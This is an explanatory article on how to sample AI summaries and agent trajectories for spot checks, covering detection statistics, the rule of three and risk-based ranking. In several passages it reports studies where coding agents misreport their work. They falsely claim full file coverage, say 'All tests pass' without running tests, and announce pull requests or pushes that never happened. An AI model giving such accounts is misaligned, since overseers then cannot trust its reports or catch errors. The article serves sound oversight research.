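# Sampling strategies for spot-checking source material behind AI summaries

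## What a spot check of an AI summary is and what it is for

In a spot check of AI summaries, a reviewer compares some of the summaries with the material they describe. The material may be a contract, a medical consultation or the record of an AI agent, which is a program that carries out a task on its own through actions such as opening files and running commands. People who supervise AI systems usually have far more of this material than they can read, so they decide from the summary whether to merge a code change or sign a clinical note, and only occasionally open the original.

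The *source* of a summary is the full document, record or log that it summarizes. When the source is the complete log of an agent's actions, tool results and messages during one run, it is usually called a *trajectory*. A reviewer with many summaries has to decide which sources to open, and then which parts of them to read. The reviewer can do a *full reading*, which covers the whole source behind one summary, or a *span check*, which covers only the passage that the summary cites for a claim.

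Developers who work with coding agents tend to make both decisions by intuition. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them, 12 from a single large technology firm, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. These developers rarely watched an agent work and focused on its output. One described doing "spot checks or high-level checks" to make sure the agent had not missed important files. Another looked over the code's method signatures and the agent's closing list of changes, and was satisfied when "it did the right thing based on what it said". Some relied on a plan or a passing test instead of reviewing the code, although one read every line of anything that went into a larger system. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to volume, which seems fair. But developers who check this way don't know how likely they were to catch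 a given error, and comparing an agent's summary with the same agent's stated reasoning is a weak test of either.

### Errors that would change the decision

A *commission error* is a statement in the summary that the source contradicts or does not support. An *omission error* is something important in the source that the summary leaves out. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) found both kinds when they asked 12 models to review sets of files and checked the trajectories to see which files each model had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the model left at least one required file entirely unread. Of these runs, 52.8% ended in a report that falsely claimed full coverage (commission), and 27.5% ended in a report that did not mention the gap (omission). The remaining reports disclosed the gap. The scenarios were deliberately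 demanding, so the rates do not carry over to agent work in general.

Many errors in a summary do not matter to the reader. A *decisive error* is one that would change the reviewer's decision if the reviewer knew about it, so whether an error is decisive depends on both the decision and the text. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases. In one, an agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten; the new items existed and only the count was wrong. In the other, an agent reported that a fix was already part of a pull request (a proposed code change), but that request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. Anyone who relied on the second report would have believed that the merged code contained the fix.

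A decisive error can also be tiny. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people supervise an agent that operates a web browser. One participant asked for a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's text log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

### How much of the work a report covers

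Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of an agent's work appears in its report to the reader. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions, with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 recorded actions. They treated the agent's final message in each session as its self-report and had a language model split it into separate claims. They matched each claim to at most one action in the log. Simple rules handled claims that named a file or a command, and a language model judged the rest, a little over half.

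Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. A model given only the report and asked to reconstruct the types of action taken scored 0.20 on average on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and surplus entries.

The 9% figure shows how much of the source lies outside the report, not how often reports contain omission errors. Each claim could match only one action, so four claims could account for at most four of 59 actions, about 7%, however much work they described. A claim to have updated every form in an application would match just one action. Most of the unmentioned actions are presumably routine searches and file reads that no reviewer wants listed. The figure is also a poor warning sign, because in sessions where the developer later changed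 or removed the agent's code, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure commission errors, but their method failed validation. The model had judged 35.3% of claims unsupported by the log. To check this, the researchers hand-coded 99 claims without seeing the model's verdicts. They agreed with the model on 56% of the claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.185 (0 is agreement at chance level, 1 is perfect agreement). The model accepted 67% of the claims as supported, while the researchers accepted 36%. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model had accepted a claim that the researchers rejected. They therefore published the commission rate but drew no conclusion from it. The 36% can't be used to estimate the rate across all claims either, because they had sampled the 99 claims separately from each of the model's verdict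 categories.

In three reports from this exercise, the agent claimed an outcome without taking the action that would have produced it. In one, it claimed "All tests pass" but had only searched the test files for text and had never run a test. In another, it announced a new pull request, but the session log contained no command to create one. In the third, it claimed to have pushed changes to the shared repository, but the log ended with a status check. Claims about outcomes made up 32% of all claims in the study.

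Yang and colleagues used human annotation to produce a usable rate from the same collection. One author compared each of 435 work reports with the records that preceded it, and another verified the result. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those had two or more. They present this rate as a description of their sample, not of the whole collection. The rate also doesn't separate decisive errors from minor ones, since a miscounted to-do list counts the same as a claimed fix that never shipped.

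### One base rate for serious errors

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) separates serious errors from trivial ones in visit notes drafted by a system that listens to consultations. During two months in 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used the system for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them. They rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it, with 4 and 5 meaning serious or imminent risk.

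| Error type | Notes with such an error | Notes with one of severity 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Hallucination (content nobody discussed) | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Accidental inclusion (real content, wrong or misattributed) | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |
| Any type | 114 (32.0%) | 19 (5.3%) |

The last column adds up to more than 19 because some notes had more than one serious error. Omissions were the most common fault, but only about one in nine was serious, compared with more than one in five hallucinations. The serious errors included a false statement that a patient had diabetes and the omission of a CT scan the clinician had discussed.

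The physicians were volunteers who rated their own visits, usually on the same day, with no second rater. They could notice an omission because they remembered the conversation, an advantage that a supervisor who was not in the room lacks. The 5.3% is best treated as a rough estimate for one product in one setting.

### An invented batch of 2,000 agent runs

The following batch is invented, and it serves to compare strategies in the same units.

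| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Agent runs, each with a summary (N) | 2,000 |
| Runs with a decisive error (K) | 10 |
| of which commission errors | 3, each contradicted by its own cited passage |
| of which omission errors | 7 |
| Cited claims per summary | 4 (8,000 in the batch) |
| Time for a full reading | 60 minutes |
| Time for a span check | 3 minutes |
| Budget | 100 hours |

Reading everything would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The budget allows either n = 100 full readings, a sampling rate f = n/N of 5%, or 2,000 span checks, enough to check one claim in four.

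The rate of decisive errors is set at 0.5% of the runs, a tenth of the serious-error rate in the clinical notes, because the choice of what to check matters most when errors are rare. The split between three commissions and seven omissions is also an assumption. Among the serious errors in the clinical notes, hallucinations and accidental inclusions together outnumbered omissions by two to one, and span checks would look better with that mix than they do here.

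A reviewer can open the right source and still miss the problem. *Reviewer sensitivity*, d, is the probability that a reviewer who reads source material containing a decisive error notices the error. Two measures describe how well a plan performs. Its *detection probability* is the chance that a round of checks finds at least one decisive error, given that some exist. Its *capture rate* is the share of all decisive errors that are in the items chosen for checking.

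### Catching, estimating and deterring

A reviewer may check summaries to catch errors in those at hand, to estimate how often summaries in the whole batch are wrong, or to give whoever produces them a reason to be accurate. These purposes require different sampling plans.

Reviewers can catch more errors by looking where errors are likely. A *risk score* is a number, usually produced by a model, that ranks items by how likely they are to be wrong. Suppose the reviewer of the invented batch reads the 100 runs with the highest scores, and they contain four of the ten decisive errors. That is a capture rate of 40%, whereas a random 100 would contain half an error on average. But using four errors in 100 readings to estimate the total would suggest 80 bad runs in the batch, eight times the true number. Reweighting cannot correct this, because it needs a known, nonzero *inclusion probability*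 for every item, meaning the chance that the plan selects it, and 1,900 of the runs had no chance of selection. A random sample of 100 gives every run the same 5% chance and supports an unbiased estimate, but it will probably contain none of the ten errors.

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), runs two audit programmes for this reason. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes the first, a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year. The agency divides taxpayers into groups and draws at random within each to estimate misreporting, a use confirmed in *Tax Gap* (2024) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. To recover unpaid tax, the second programme targets returns that look suspicious, and the agency leaves those results out of the estimate. Henderson and colleagues also simulated audit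 selection on past returns. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted adjustment worked well for finding money but produced substantially biased estimates of misreporting. Adding even a small share of random picks greatly reduced the bias.

A spot check can also deter careless work, but only if even items that look safe have some chance of being checked. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), a game-theoretic analysis, notes that an agent certain of an audit has no incentive to misreport. By the same logic, a producer who can predict which items will go unchecked has little reason to take care over them.

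This can work well with people. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) analysed students who grade each other's work. A teaching assistant regrades a random share of the work. Students earn a reward for agreeing with the assistant on that share and a fixed reward for the rest. With suitable rewards, each student's best strategy is to grade carefully and honestly, whatever the others do.

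The kind of check matters too. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) compared audited self-employed Americans with similar unaudited taxpayers. Reported tax rose by an average of 42% over two years after early face-to-face audits. It fell by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second after early postal audits, which cost less than a tenth as much. Later postal audits raised reported tax, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

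Whether checks deter an AI model depends on what happens to the results. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a system in training that gains some extra reward B from a persuasive but wrong answer. An audit takes place with probability p, and G is the gap between the reward for an answer that passes and the reward for one that fails. Training favours accuracy only when

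p × G > B.

At the 5% sampling rate of the invented batch, G would have to be more than 20 times B. The simple version of the model assumes that every audit reaches the right verdict. If the reviewer notices only half of the errors (d = 0.5), G would have to be more than 40 times B. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentivized" only for behaviour that the training signal makes more likely, and a reviewer who corrects a summary and files it away sends no training signal.

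There is little direct evidence on deterrence in AI summarisers. Agarwal and colleagues cut false answers by up to 52% using adaptive rewards for a small coding model and its automated auditor, but they did not test human spot checks. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI earlier reported training a model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Three later OpenAI models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. Nobody can tell how much such training helped without a version of those models that skipped it.

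## Random sampling and its detection rates

The simplest way to choose which sources to open is to draw them at random, so that every possible set of n runs has the same chance of selection. The reviewer can then calculate the detection probability before opening any sources, which is not possible when picking whichever runs are convenient. If some runs are more likely to be drawn than others, the calculation needs different formulas.

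We assume for now that the reviewer notices every decisive error in the sources they read (d = 1). Real reviewers miss some, so their detection rates are lower than the calculated ones.

### The chance of finding at least one error

It is easiest to start with the chance of finding nothing. Of the N runs in a batch, K contain a decisive error, so the first run drawn is sound with probability (N − K)/N. If it is sound, N − 1 runs remain and N − K − 1 of them are sound, so the next draw is sound with probability (N − K − 1)/(N − 1). Multiplying n fractions of this kind gives the chance that the whole sample is sound, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the detection probability:

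P(at least one error) = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n).

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the number of samples that contain no errors divided by the number of all possible samples. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric formula.

In the invented batch, N is 2,000, K is 10 and n is 100, and the formula gives a detection rate of 40.2%. A sample contains half an error on average, but the detection rate is below 50% because some samples contain more than one. About 60% of samples contain none of the ten errors, 32% contain exactly one, and 9% contain two or more. These figures hold wherever the errors are in the batch, even if all ten come from the same afternoon. However, clustering matters when a reviewer spreads checks over time.

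Two approximations avoid the long product. Suppose that the reviewer put each run back before drawing the next. Every draw would then hit an error with probability K/N, and the detection probability would be

1 − (1 − K/N)^n = 1 − 0.995^100 = 39.4%.

This is slightly too low, because a reviewer who samples with replacement sometimes reads the same run twice.

The other approximation turns the problem around. Aslam, Popa and Rivest (2007), in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, worked out how many precincts election officials should recount by hand. They point out that the exact formula gives the same answer if the errors and the readings swap roles. Instead of asking whether 100 readings avoid ten errors, one can ask whether ten errors avoid the 100 runs being read. Each error has a chance of f = 5% of being in the sample. If these chances are treated as independent,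 the detection probability is

1 − (1 − f)^K = 1 − 0.95^10 = 40.1%.

Neither approximation can overstate the chance of detection. The version based on f is closer when there are fewer errors than readings, which is usually the case when errors are rare. It is also easier to reason with, because each additional error in the batch gives the reviewer another 5% chance of catching one.

### Discovery sampling

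Auditors often use discovery sampling to work out how large a sample they need. They choose the highest rate of bad items they could tolerate, then make the sample large enough that it will probably contain at least one bad item if the true rate is at or above that limit. PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, a US government laboratory's guide to sampling software, applies the method to contaminated rooms but says it works for any finite collection of items. It also assumes that the inspector classifies every sampled item correctly.

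The method suits auditors who expect to find no defects. According to *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, these auditors presume that the inventory complies, so a single defective item is unusual and often triggers some action. A reviewer who trusts an AI summariser but wants to check whether that trust is misplaced is in much the same position.

The with-replacement approximation gives the sample size directly. If p is the chosen limit and c is the detection probability the auditor wants, then (1 − p)^n must be no more than 1 − c, so

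n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

*Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities*, a working table from the US food-safety inspectorate (FSIS), lists the sample sizes needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation: 59 if the violation rate is 5%, about 300 at 1%, 598 at 0.5% and 2,995 at 0.1%. An error that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many checks to find.

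Researchers have recently begun applying the same arithmetic to AI oversight. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that auditors question developers about AI-written work to see whether any responsible person understands it. If a quarter of these audits would end in failure, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure. If 5% would, it takes 90. These figures assume that failures are independent. At lower rates, Bodkin and colleagues say, auditors have to rely on signs of risk to detect problems early. That advice is sensible for the invented batch, where the rate is 0.5% and the FSIS table requires 919 samples for the same 99% chance.

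*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) sets out a protocol for auditing AI research agents. One of its tests runs a series of fresh episodes and checks whether any of them recovers a particular result. Excluding a recovery rate of 5% at 99% confidence takes 90 episodes with no recoveries, and the audits used 96. If the true rate were 1%, however, 96 episodes would have only a 62% chance of including at least one recovery.

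Under the same protocol, if a system makes k attempts and keeps the best, the whole search counts as one episode. This is because the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which can be far more than p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Similarly, a manager who bases one decision on 20 summaries, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a decisive error, has a 9.5% chance of relying on at least one bad summary, so the natural item to sample is the set of 20.

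### The Aslam–Popa–Rivest formula

The FSIS figure of 598 is larger than necessary for a batch of 2,000, because a reviewer does not read the same run twice. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, explains this by counting distinct items. A rough rule for sampling with replacement is to make 3N/K draws, which is 600 here. Those draws would include many repeats and reach only about 518 different runs, so reading 518 different runs should work about as well.

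Rivest had no proof of this correction, only computer tests that supported it. Aslam and colleagues supplied a proof and a slightly tighter formula. To find at least one of K errors with probability c, the reviewer should read

n = (N − (K − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/K))

runs, rounded up to a whole number.

The formula follows from the swapped version of the problem. The chance that all K errors escape is a product of K factors, beginning with 1 − n/N, then 1 − n/(N − 1), and ending with 1 − n/(N − K + 1). The average of the denominators is N − (K − 1)/2. Putting this average in place of every denominator turns the product into a simple power,

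(1 − n/(N − (K − 1)/2))^K.

Aslam and colleagues used standard inequalities between averages to show that this power is never smaller than the true chance of escape. Setting it equal to 1 − c and solving for n gives the formula, so the sample size it gives is never too small. In their tests on batches of up to 10,000 items, the sample size was never more than one item too large.

For the invented batch and c = 0.95, the calculation is 1,995.5 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) = 516.6, which rounds up to 517. The exact hypergeometric formula also gives 517. At an hour each, 517 readings would take more than five times the budget.

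| Runs with a decisive error (K) | Errors in 100 readings, on average | Chance that 100 readings find at least one | Readings for a 50% chance | Readings for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5.0% | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40.2% | 134 | 517 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 92.6% | 28 | 115 |

With 50 errors in the batch, the 100-hour budget is nearly enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one. With one error, the formulas reduce to f, the share of the batch that the reviewer reads, so a 95% chance of finding it requires reading 95% of the batch. With two errors, the reviewer must still read 1,553 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

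The right value of K depends on the decision. In an election audit, it comes from the margin of victory. Aslam and colleagues assume that a cheat would not dare to change more than 20% of the votes in any precinct. Each vote moved from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two, so a corrupted precinct can shift the margin by at most 40% of its votes. To overturn a lead of 1% in a county with 400 precincts of equal size, the cheat must therefore corrupt at least ten of them. An audit of 103 precincts has a 95% chance of including at least one of the corrupted precincts.

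AI summaries are often a harder case. It takes ten bad precincts to make that election result wrong, but one bad summary is enough to make a reviewer merge a broken code change. Random sampling is a reasonable way to decide whether a summariser makes too many errors to trust across a batch, but a poor way to protect each decision.

The detection probability can also make a plan look better than it is. A reviewer who reads 517 runs has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten errors, but the average capture rate is only 26%, so about seven of the ten remain unread. Finding the first error is useful mainly if it leads the reviewer to check further. In the election case, Aslam and colleagues expect officials to respond to a bad precinct with a wider investigation. A reviewer who corrects the one bad summary and approves the other 1,999 has gained very little.

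### What a clean sample proves

If a reviewer reads 100 runs and finds nothing wrong, the batch may still contain errors. The invented batch has ten decisive errors, and finding none of them in a sample of 100 is the most likely outcome. Factories once accepted a lot only if the sample was perfect, a habit that *Acceptance Sampling*, a chapter of the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, traces to the mistaken belief that a perfect sample guarantees a perfect lot.

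A clean sample does exclude high error rates, because they would probably have produced at least one error. The usual cut-off is a 5% chance of seeing none. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives the highest rate that remains plausible by this standard:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The limit is therefore about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

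For n = 100, the exact form gives 2.95% and the shortcut gives 3%, or 59 and 60 bad runs in a batch of 2,000. The hypergeometric formula, which accounts for the batch's finite size, gives a limit of 57. So after 100 clean readings, the 1,900 unread runs could still contain dozens of decisive errors. To rule out ten or more at the same confidence level, the reviewer would need 517 clean readings, which matches the table because the calculation is the same.

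In the early years of keyhole surgery, some surgeons claimed a death rate of zero based on their own operations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, asked them to keep the rule of three in mind and recommended it for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a death can conclude only that the risk of death is probably below 3%, and 3% would be a very high death rate for a routine procedure.

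The upper limit given by the rule of three is sometimes below the true rate. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent* (2026) includes a simulation in which the true rate was known. At one level of difficulty, a random scheduler had a chance of exactly 1 in 70, or 1.43%, of succeeding, yet it failed in all 256 trials. The probability of this was about 2.5%. The rule of three would have put the upper limit at 1.2%. A 95% limit can be too low in up to one sample in 20.

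The researchers also used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing from the observed results. It did worse, showing no uncertainty, because redrawing from a set of failures can only produce more failures. A reviewer who enters 100 clean readings into standard statistical software could get the same false reassurance. The Wilson interval, a textbook formula that allows for events not yet observed, extended to 1.48%, just far enough to include the true rate.

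Treating the upper limit as an estimate of the rate is also a mistake. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety staff use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale. This can make a side effect not seen in the trials look more common than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits, though meant to be conservative, may backfire when used in later calculations.

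The invented batch shows how that could happen. After 100 clean readings, the reviewer cautiously assumes an error rate of 3% and plans the next round, on a similar batch, to have a 95% chance of finding an error. At that rate, a batch of 2,000 runs would contain 60 errors, and 96 readings would be enough. But if the next batch also contains only ten errors, 96 readings have a 39% chance of finding one. Assuming a high error rate made the sample too small, so the cautious assumption when planning a search is that errors are rare.

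*The Role of Informative Priors* recommends combining the clean sample with whatever else is known. Suppose that before reading anything, the reviewer thought the batch was equally likely to contain ten decisive errors or none. A clean sample of 100 is certain if there are no errors and has a 60% probability if there are ten. After 100 clean readings, the probability of ten errors therefore falls from 50% to 37%. After 517, it would fall to about 5%. The result depends on the starting belief, which can be hard to defend, but the reviewer at least has to state it.

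All of these results apply to a sample with no errors. A reviewer who is willing to accept one error and still draw the same conclusion has to read more. *Planning*, a chapter of an online textbook on audit sampling, gives figures for an auditor who wants 95% assurance that fewer than 3% of 1,000 items are wrong. The auditor has to check 94 items if tolerating no errors and 147 if tolerating one. An auditor who checks only 94 items and finds an error has not done enough work to support the intended conclusion.

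### Sample size and percentage

Organisations often set their checking rule as a percentage, such as 5% of all summaries. Whether this makes sense depends on whether they want to estimate the error rate or catch particular errors.

The number of readings matters much more than the percentage read when estimating the rate. *Acceptance Sampling* illustrates this with factory lots in which 4% of the items are defective. An inspector checks 10% of each lot and accepts the lot if the sample contains no defects. The inspector accepts 81% of lots of 50 items, 65% of lots of 100, 42% of lots of 200 and fewer than 2% of lots of 1,000, because the sample grows from five items to 100. The textbook also notes that a producer of poor goods would have a strong motive to submit them in small lots.

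When the sample size is fixed instead, the size of the lot hardly matters. With a sample of 20 items and a defect rate of 5%, the inspector accepts 35.5% of 1,000-item lots and would accept 35.8% of lots of unlimited size. Rivest compares this to taking a handful of well-mixed sand in which a few grains are black. The handful is as likely to contain a black grain whether it comes from a cup, a bucket or a beach.

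The precision of an estimate also depends much more on the sample size than on the batch size. If 5% of summaries contain some error, a random sample of 100 from a very large batch estimates that rate with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. In a batch of 2,000, the standard error is 2.1 points. In either case, a reviewer who wants to halve it has to read roughly four times as many runs.

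The chance of catching a particular error depends only on the share of runs sampled, n/N. Suppose the invented batch grew to 200,000 runs with 1,000 decisive errors, and the reviewer still read 100 runs. The chance of finding at least one error would barely change, from 40.2% to 39.4%, but the chance of finding any particular error would fall from 5% to 0.05%.

The opposite happens when the percentage stays at 5% and the error rate at 0.5%. A batch of 200 runs contains one decisive error, and the reviewer has a 5% chance of finding it. A batch of 2,000 contains ten, and the chance of finding at least one is 40%. A batch of 20,000 contains 100, and the chance is more than 99%. The reviewer of the largest batch will almost certainly learn that something is wrong, but each individual error is still 95% likely to go unread, as in the smallest batch.

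Fixed percentages are therefore hard to justify as a general rule for detection. Aslam and colleagues criticise laws that require officials to audit a set share of precincts, such as 1%. By the rule of three, a 1% sample has a 95% chance of finding a bad item only if there are at least 300 of them. For a 5% sample, the minimum is 60, six times as many as the invented batch contains. Reading 5% of that batch at random misses an average of 9.5 of its ten decisive errors. A reviewer who chooses at random can improve on that only by reading more.

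## Choosing checks by estimated risk

A reviewer who has some idea which summaries are likely to be wrong can catch more errors without reading more. A program gives every summary a risk score, and the reviewer checks the summaries from highest score to lowest until the budget runs out.

### Capture curves and lift

A *capture curve* shows how well a ranking works by plotting the capture rate against the share of the batch that the reviewer reads. A random order gives a straight diagonal on average, since reading 5% of the runs captures 5% of the errors. A perfect ranking of the invented batch would put the ten decisive errors in the first ten places, so the curve would reach 100% after ten readings. Real rankings usually fall in between.

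*Lift* is the capture rate divided by the share read. In the earlier example, the top 100 of the 2,000 runs contained four of the ten errors, so the lift is 40% ÷ 5% = 8. A reviewer choosing at random would have to read 800 runs to find four errors on average.

The capture rate also determines how many errors remain. If π is the share of the batch that is wrong, R the capture rate and b the share read, then according to an identity in *Auditing the Judge* (2026), the error rate among the unread items is

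π × (1 − R) / (1 − b).

In the example, this gives an error rate of 0.32%, or six errors in 1,900 unread runs. Random reading would leave the rate at 0.5% on average. So even with a lift of 8, the error rate among the unread summaries is almost two-thirds of the batch's original rate.

The chance that such a ranking exposes at least one error depends on whether the errors rank high or low together. If each of the ten errors had an independent 40% chance of being in the top 100, the chance of finding at least one would be 99.4%. But if all ten came from the same fault, and the score had a 40% chance of picking up that fault, that chance would be 40%, no better than for a random sample of 100.

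### What can feed a risk score

Some signals indicate how likely a summary is to be wrong. A second model can score the summary against its source. Several models can summarize the same source, and disagreement between their summaries suggests that at least one is wrong. Unusual content in the source, such as rare vocabulary, is also a warning sign, and a program can measure it before any summary is written.

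Other signals indicate how much an error would matter. An error in an agent's summary is more likely to have serious consequences when the agent deletes files or sends a payment than when it edits a draft, because the reviewer cannot easily undo the result. This is true even if the agent describes both kinds of work equally accurately.

A model's apparent confidence is a poor guide to its most dangerous errors, which are the ones it states confidently. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares ways of choosing which answers to financial questions a person should review. When a person could review 20% of the answers, rankings based on the models' outputs caught 7–25% of the confident wrong answers, while random choice would catch 20%. Probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activations, caught 26–40%, but customers of a commercial model usually can't see those activations.

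The form of a judge's verdict matters too. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), model reviewers quoted wrong numbers that the researchers had planted in scientific papers, yet five such errors lowered the overall score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the reviewing system similarly logged some planted errors but left them out of the final review. Ranking summaries by a judge's overall score may therefore miss errors that the judge found. It seems safer to ask the judge for a list of suspected errors and rank the summaries by that.

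### A capture curve for 46,479 translations

Drawing a capture curve requires knowing about errors at the bottom of the ranking as well as the top. Metzger (2026) estimated a capture curve for English translations from Pali, the classical language of the Theravada Buddhist canon, in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* Three language models each translated 15,493 passages.

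The preliminary risk score gave equal weight to three measures: the novelty of the Pali passage, the translation's distance from the other two models' versions, and its distance from the Pali. Novelty was high if the passage's wording was rare and unlike that of other passages. Both distances were calculated from numerical representations of the texts. Metzger divided the ranking into six strata (the top 500 translations, the rest of the top fifth, and each of the four lower fifths) and took 500 translations from each.

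A panel of three language models labelled these 3,000 translations by majority vote, using an existing English translation as an aid. The panel flagged major errors in 28.0% of the top 500, in 4.6% of the sample from the rest of the top fifth, and in 1.4–3.4% of the samples from the lower strata. Weighting each stratum by its size gives an estimated 1,363 major errors in the whole collection, a rate of 2.9%.

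| Share read, from the top | Major errors captured | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% (500 translations) | 10% | 9.5 |
| 20% | 40.0% | 2.0 |
| 40% | 63.2% | 1.6 |
| 60% | 72.7% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 87.7% | 1.1 |

The lift falls from more than 9 in the first row to 2 in the second, so a lift figure means little unless it is reported with the share read. The lower end of the curve is also uncertain, because the panel found only nine major errors in its sample from the bottom fifth, and these scale up to about 167 in the full stratum.

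The curve shows only how well the score identifies what the panel called major errors. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 of the translations. The panel recognised 85 of the 91 errors he considered major, but it also called 32 translations major errors that he considered valid or only slightly wrong.

Novelty alone captured 48.7% of major errors in the top 20%, more than the preliminary combined score, because the combined score's equal weights gave too much influence to weaker signals. Metzger's best reweighting captured 60.6%, or 54.9% on average when he tested the weights on passages he had not used to choose them.

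A panel of strong model judges did much better. They scored each translation out of 100 without seeing the English reference, and the lowest-scoring 10% of the 3,000 samples contained 81.6% of the major errors. That figure overstates the method's performance because the same three models had supplied the labels, and it comes from a sample that Metzger had deliberately filled with high-risk cases. When judged by his own labels for the 500 translations, the lowest-scoring 10% contained only 47.3% of the major errors.

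Much of that drop is due to the small budget. The 500 translations included 91 major errors, and a 10% budget covers only 50 translations, so even a perfect ranking would have captured just 55% of the errors. With a 20% budget, which is large enough to cover all the major errors in either set, the judges captured 94.7% by the panel's labels and a still impressive 73.6% by Metzger's.

The strength of the judges made a large difference. When Metzger used judges of roughly the same class as the translators, the capture rate at 10% fell from 81.6% to 61.4% by the panel's labels. A reviewer whose summaries come from the strongest available model has no stronger judge to use, and should expect a rate closer to 61.4%.

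### Ranking by what a check would achieve

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that reviewers should consider what they could do about an error as well as how likely it is. They rank answers by

value = risk × repairability × impact ÷ cost.

Repairability runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the evidence points to a single clear correction. Impact is a weight for the seriousness of the error. Cost is the effort of checking, which is set to 1 for every answer.

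Park and colleagues' benchmark has 720 answers based on public collections of financial questions and scientific claims. Half are correct, and each of the others contains one of five kinds of planted error. They measure exposure in two ways. The simpler measure is the share of wrong answers left unread, which is 100% minus the capture rate. The other also counts wrong answers that the reviewer reads but a fixed rule can't repair.

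With a 20% budget, or 144 answers, ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unread. Ranking by value left 60.0%, the lowest possible figure, since 144 readings can cover at most 40% of the 360 errors. But the value ranking captured more of the repairable errors, so exposure after repairs was 71.6%, compared with 88.1% for the risk ranking.

| Planted error | Repairability | Impact | Repairability × impact | Left unread by the value ranking |
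|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 6.7% |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 50.0% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 78.3% |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 62.5% |
| Scope distortion | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 100% |

The value ranking left unread every answer that misstated how widely a finding applies (a scope distortion). With these weights, a scope distortion certain to be wrong has a value of 0.18, less than that of a suspected wrong number with a risk of 0.2. When Park and colleagues weighted wrong answers by impact, the share left unread rose from 54.9% under the risk ranking to 66.8% under the value ranking.

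Park and colleagues chose the repairability and impact weights by hand and did not test human reviewers, so the exact percentages matter less than the mechanism. Repairability was only one cause. In a pilot with 200 answers, they ranked the answers by a language model's risk estimates alone, and the top 40 still included all 17 wrong numbers and none of the 17 scope distortions.

A wrong number is easy to score and repair because a judge can compare it with one cell of a table. But such an error doesn't necessarily change a decision, as the miscounted to-do list in the coding reports showed. An agent that claims to have reviewed every file after opening half of them overstates how much it did, which could easily change a decision. To notice this, a judge has to compare the claim with the whole trajectory.

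Repairability is also the wrong criterion for many spot checks. A reviewer who learns that an agent tested only one of three modules may not be able to correct the summary, but can refuse to merge the code. Park and colleagues' repair measure gives no credit for rejecting an answer or passing it to someone else. To find decisive errors, it is probably better to rank checks by risk × impact ÷ checking effort.

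### Choosing passages within one trajectory

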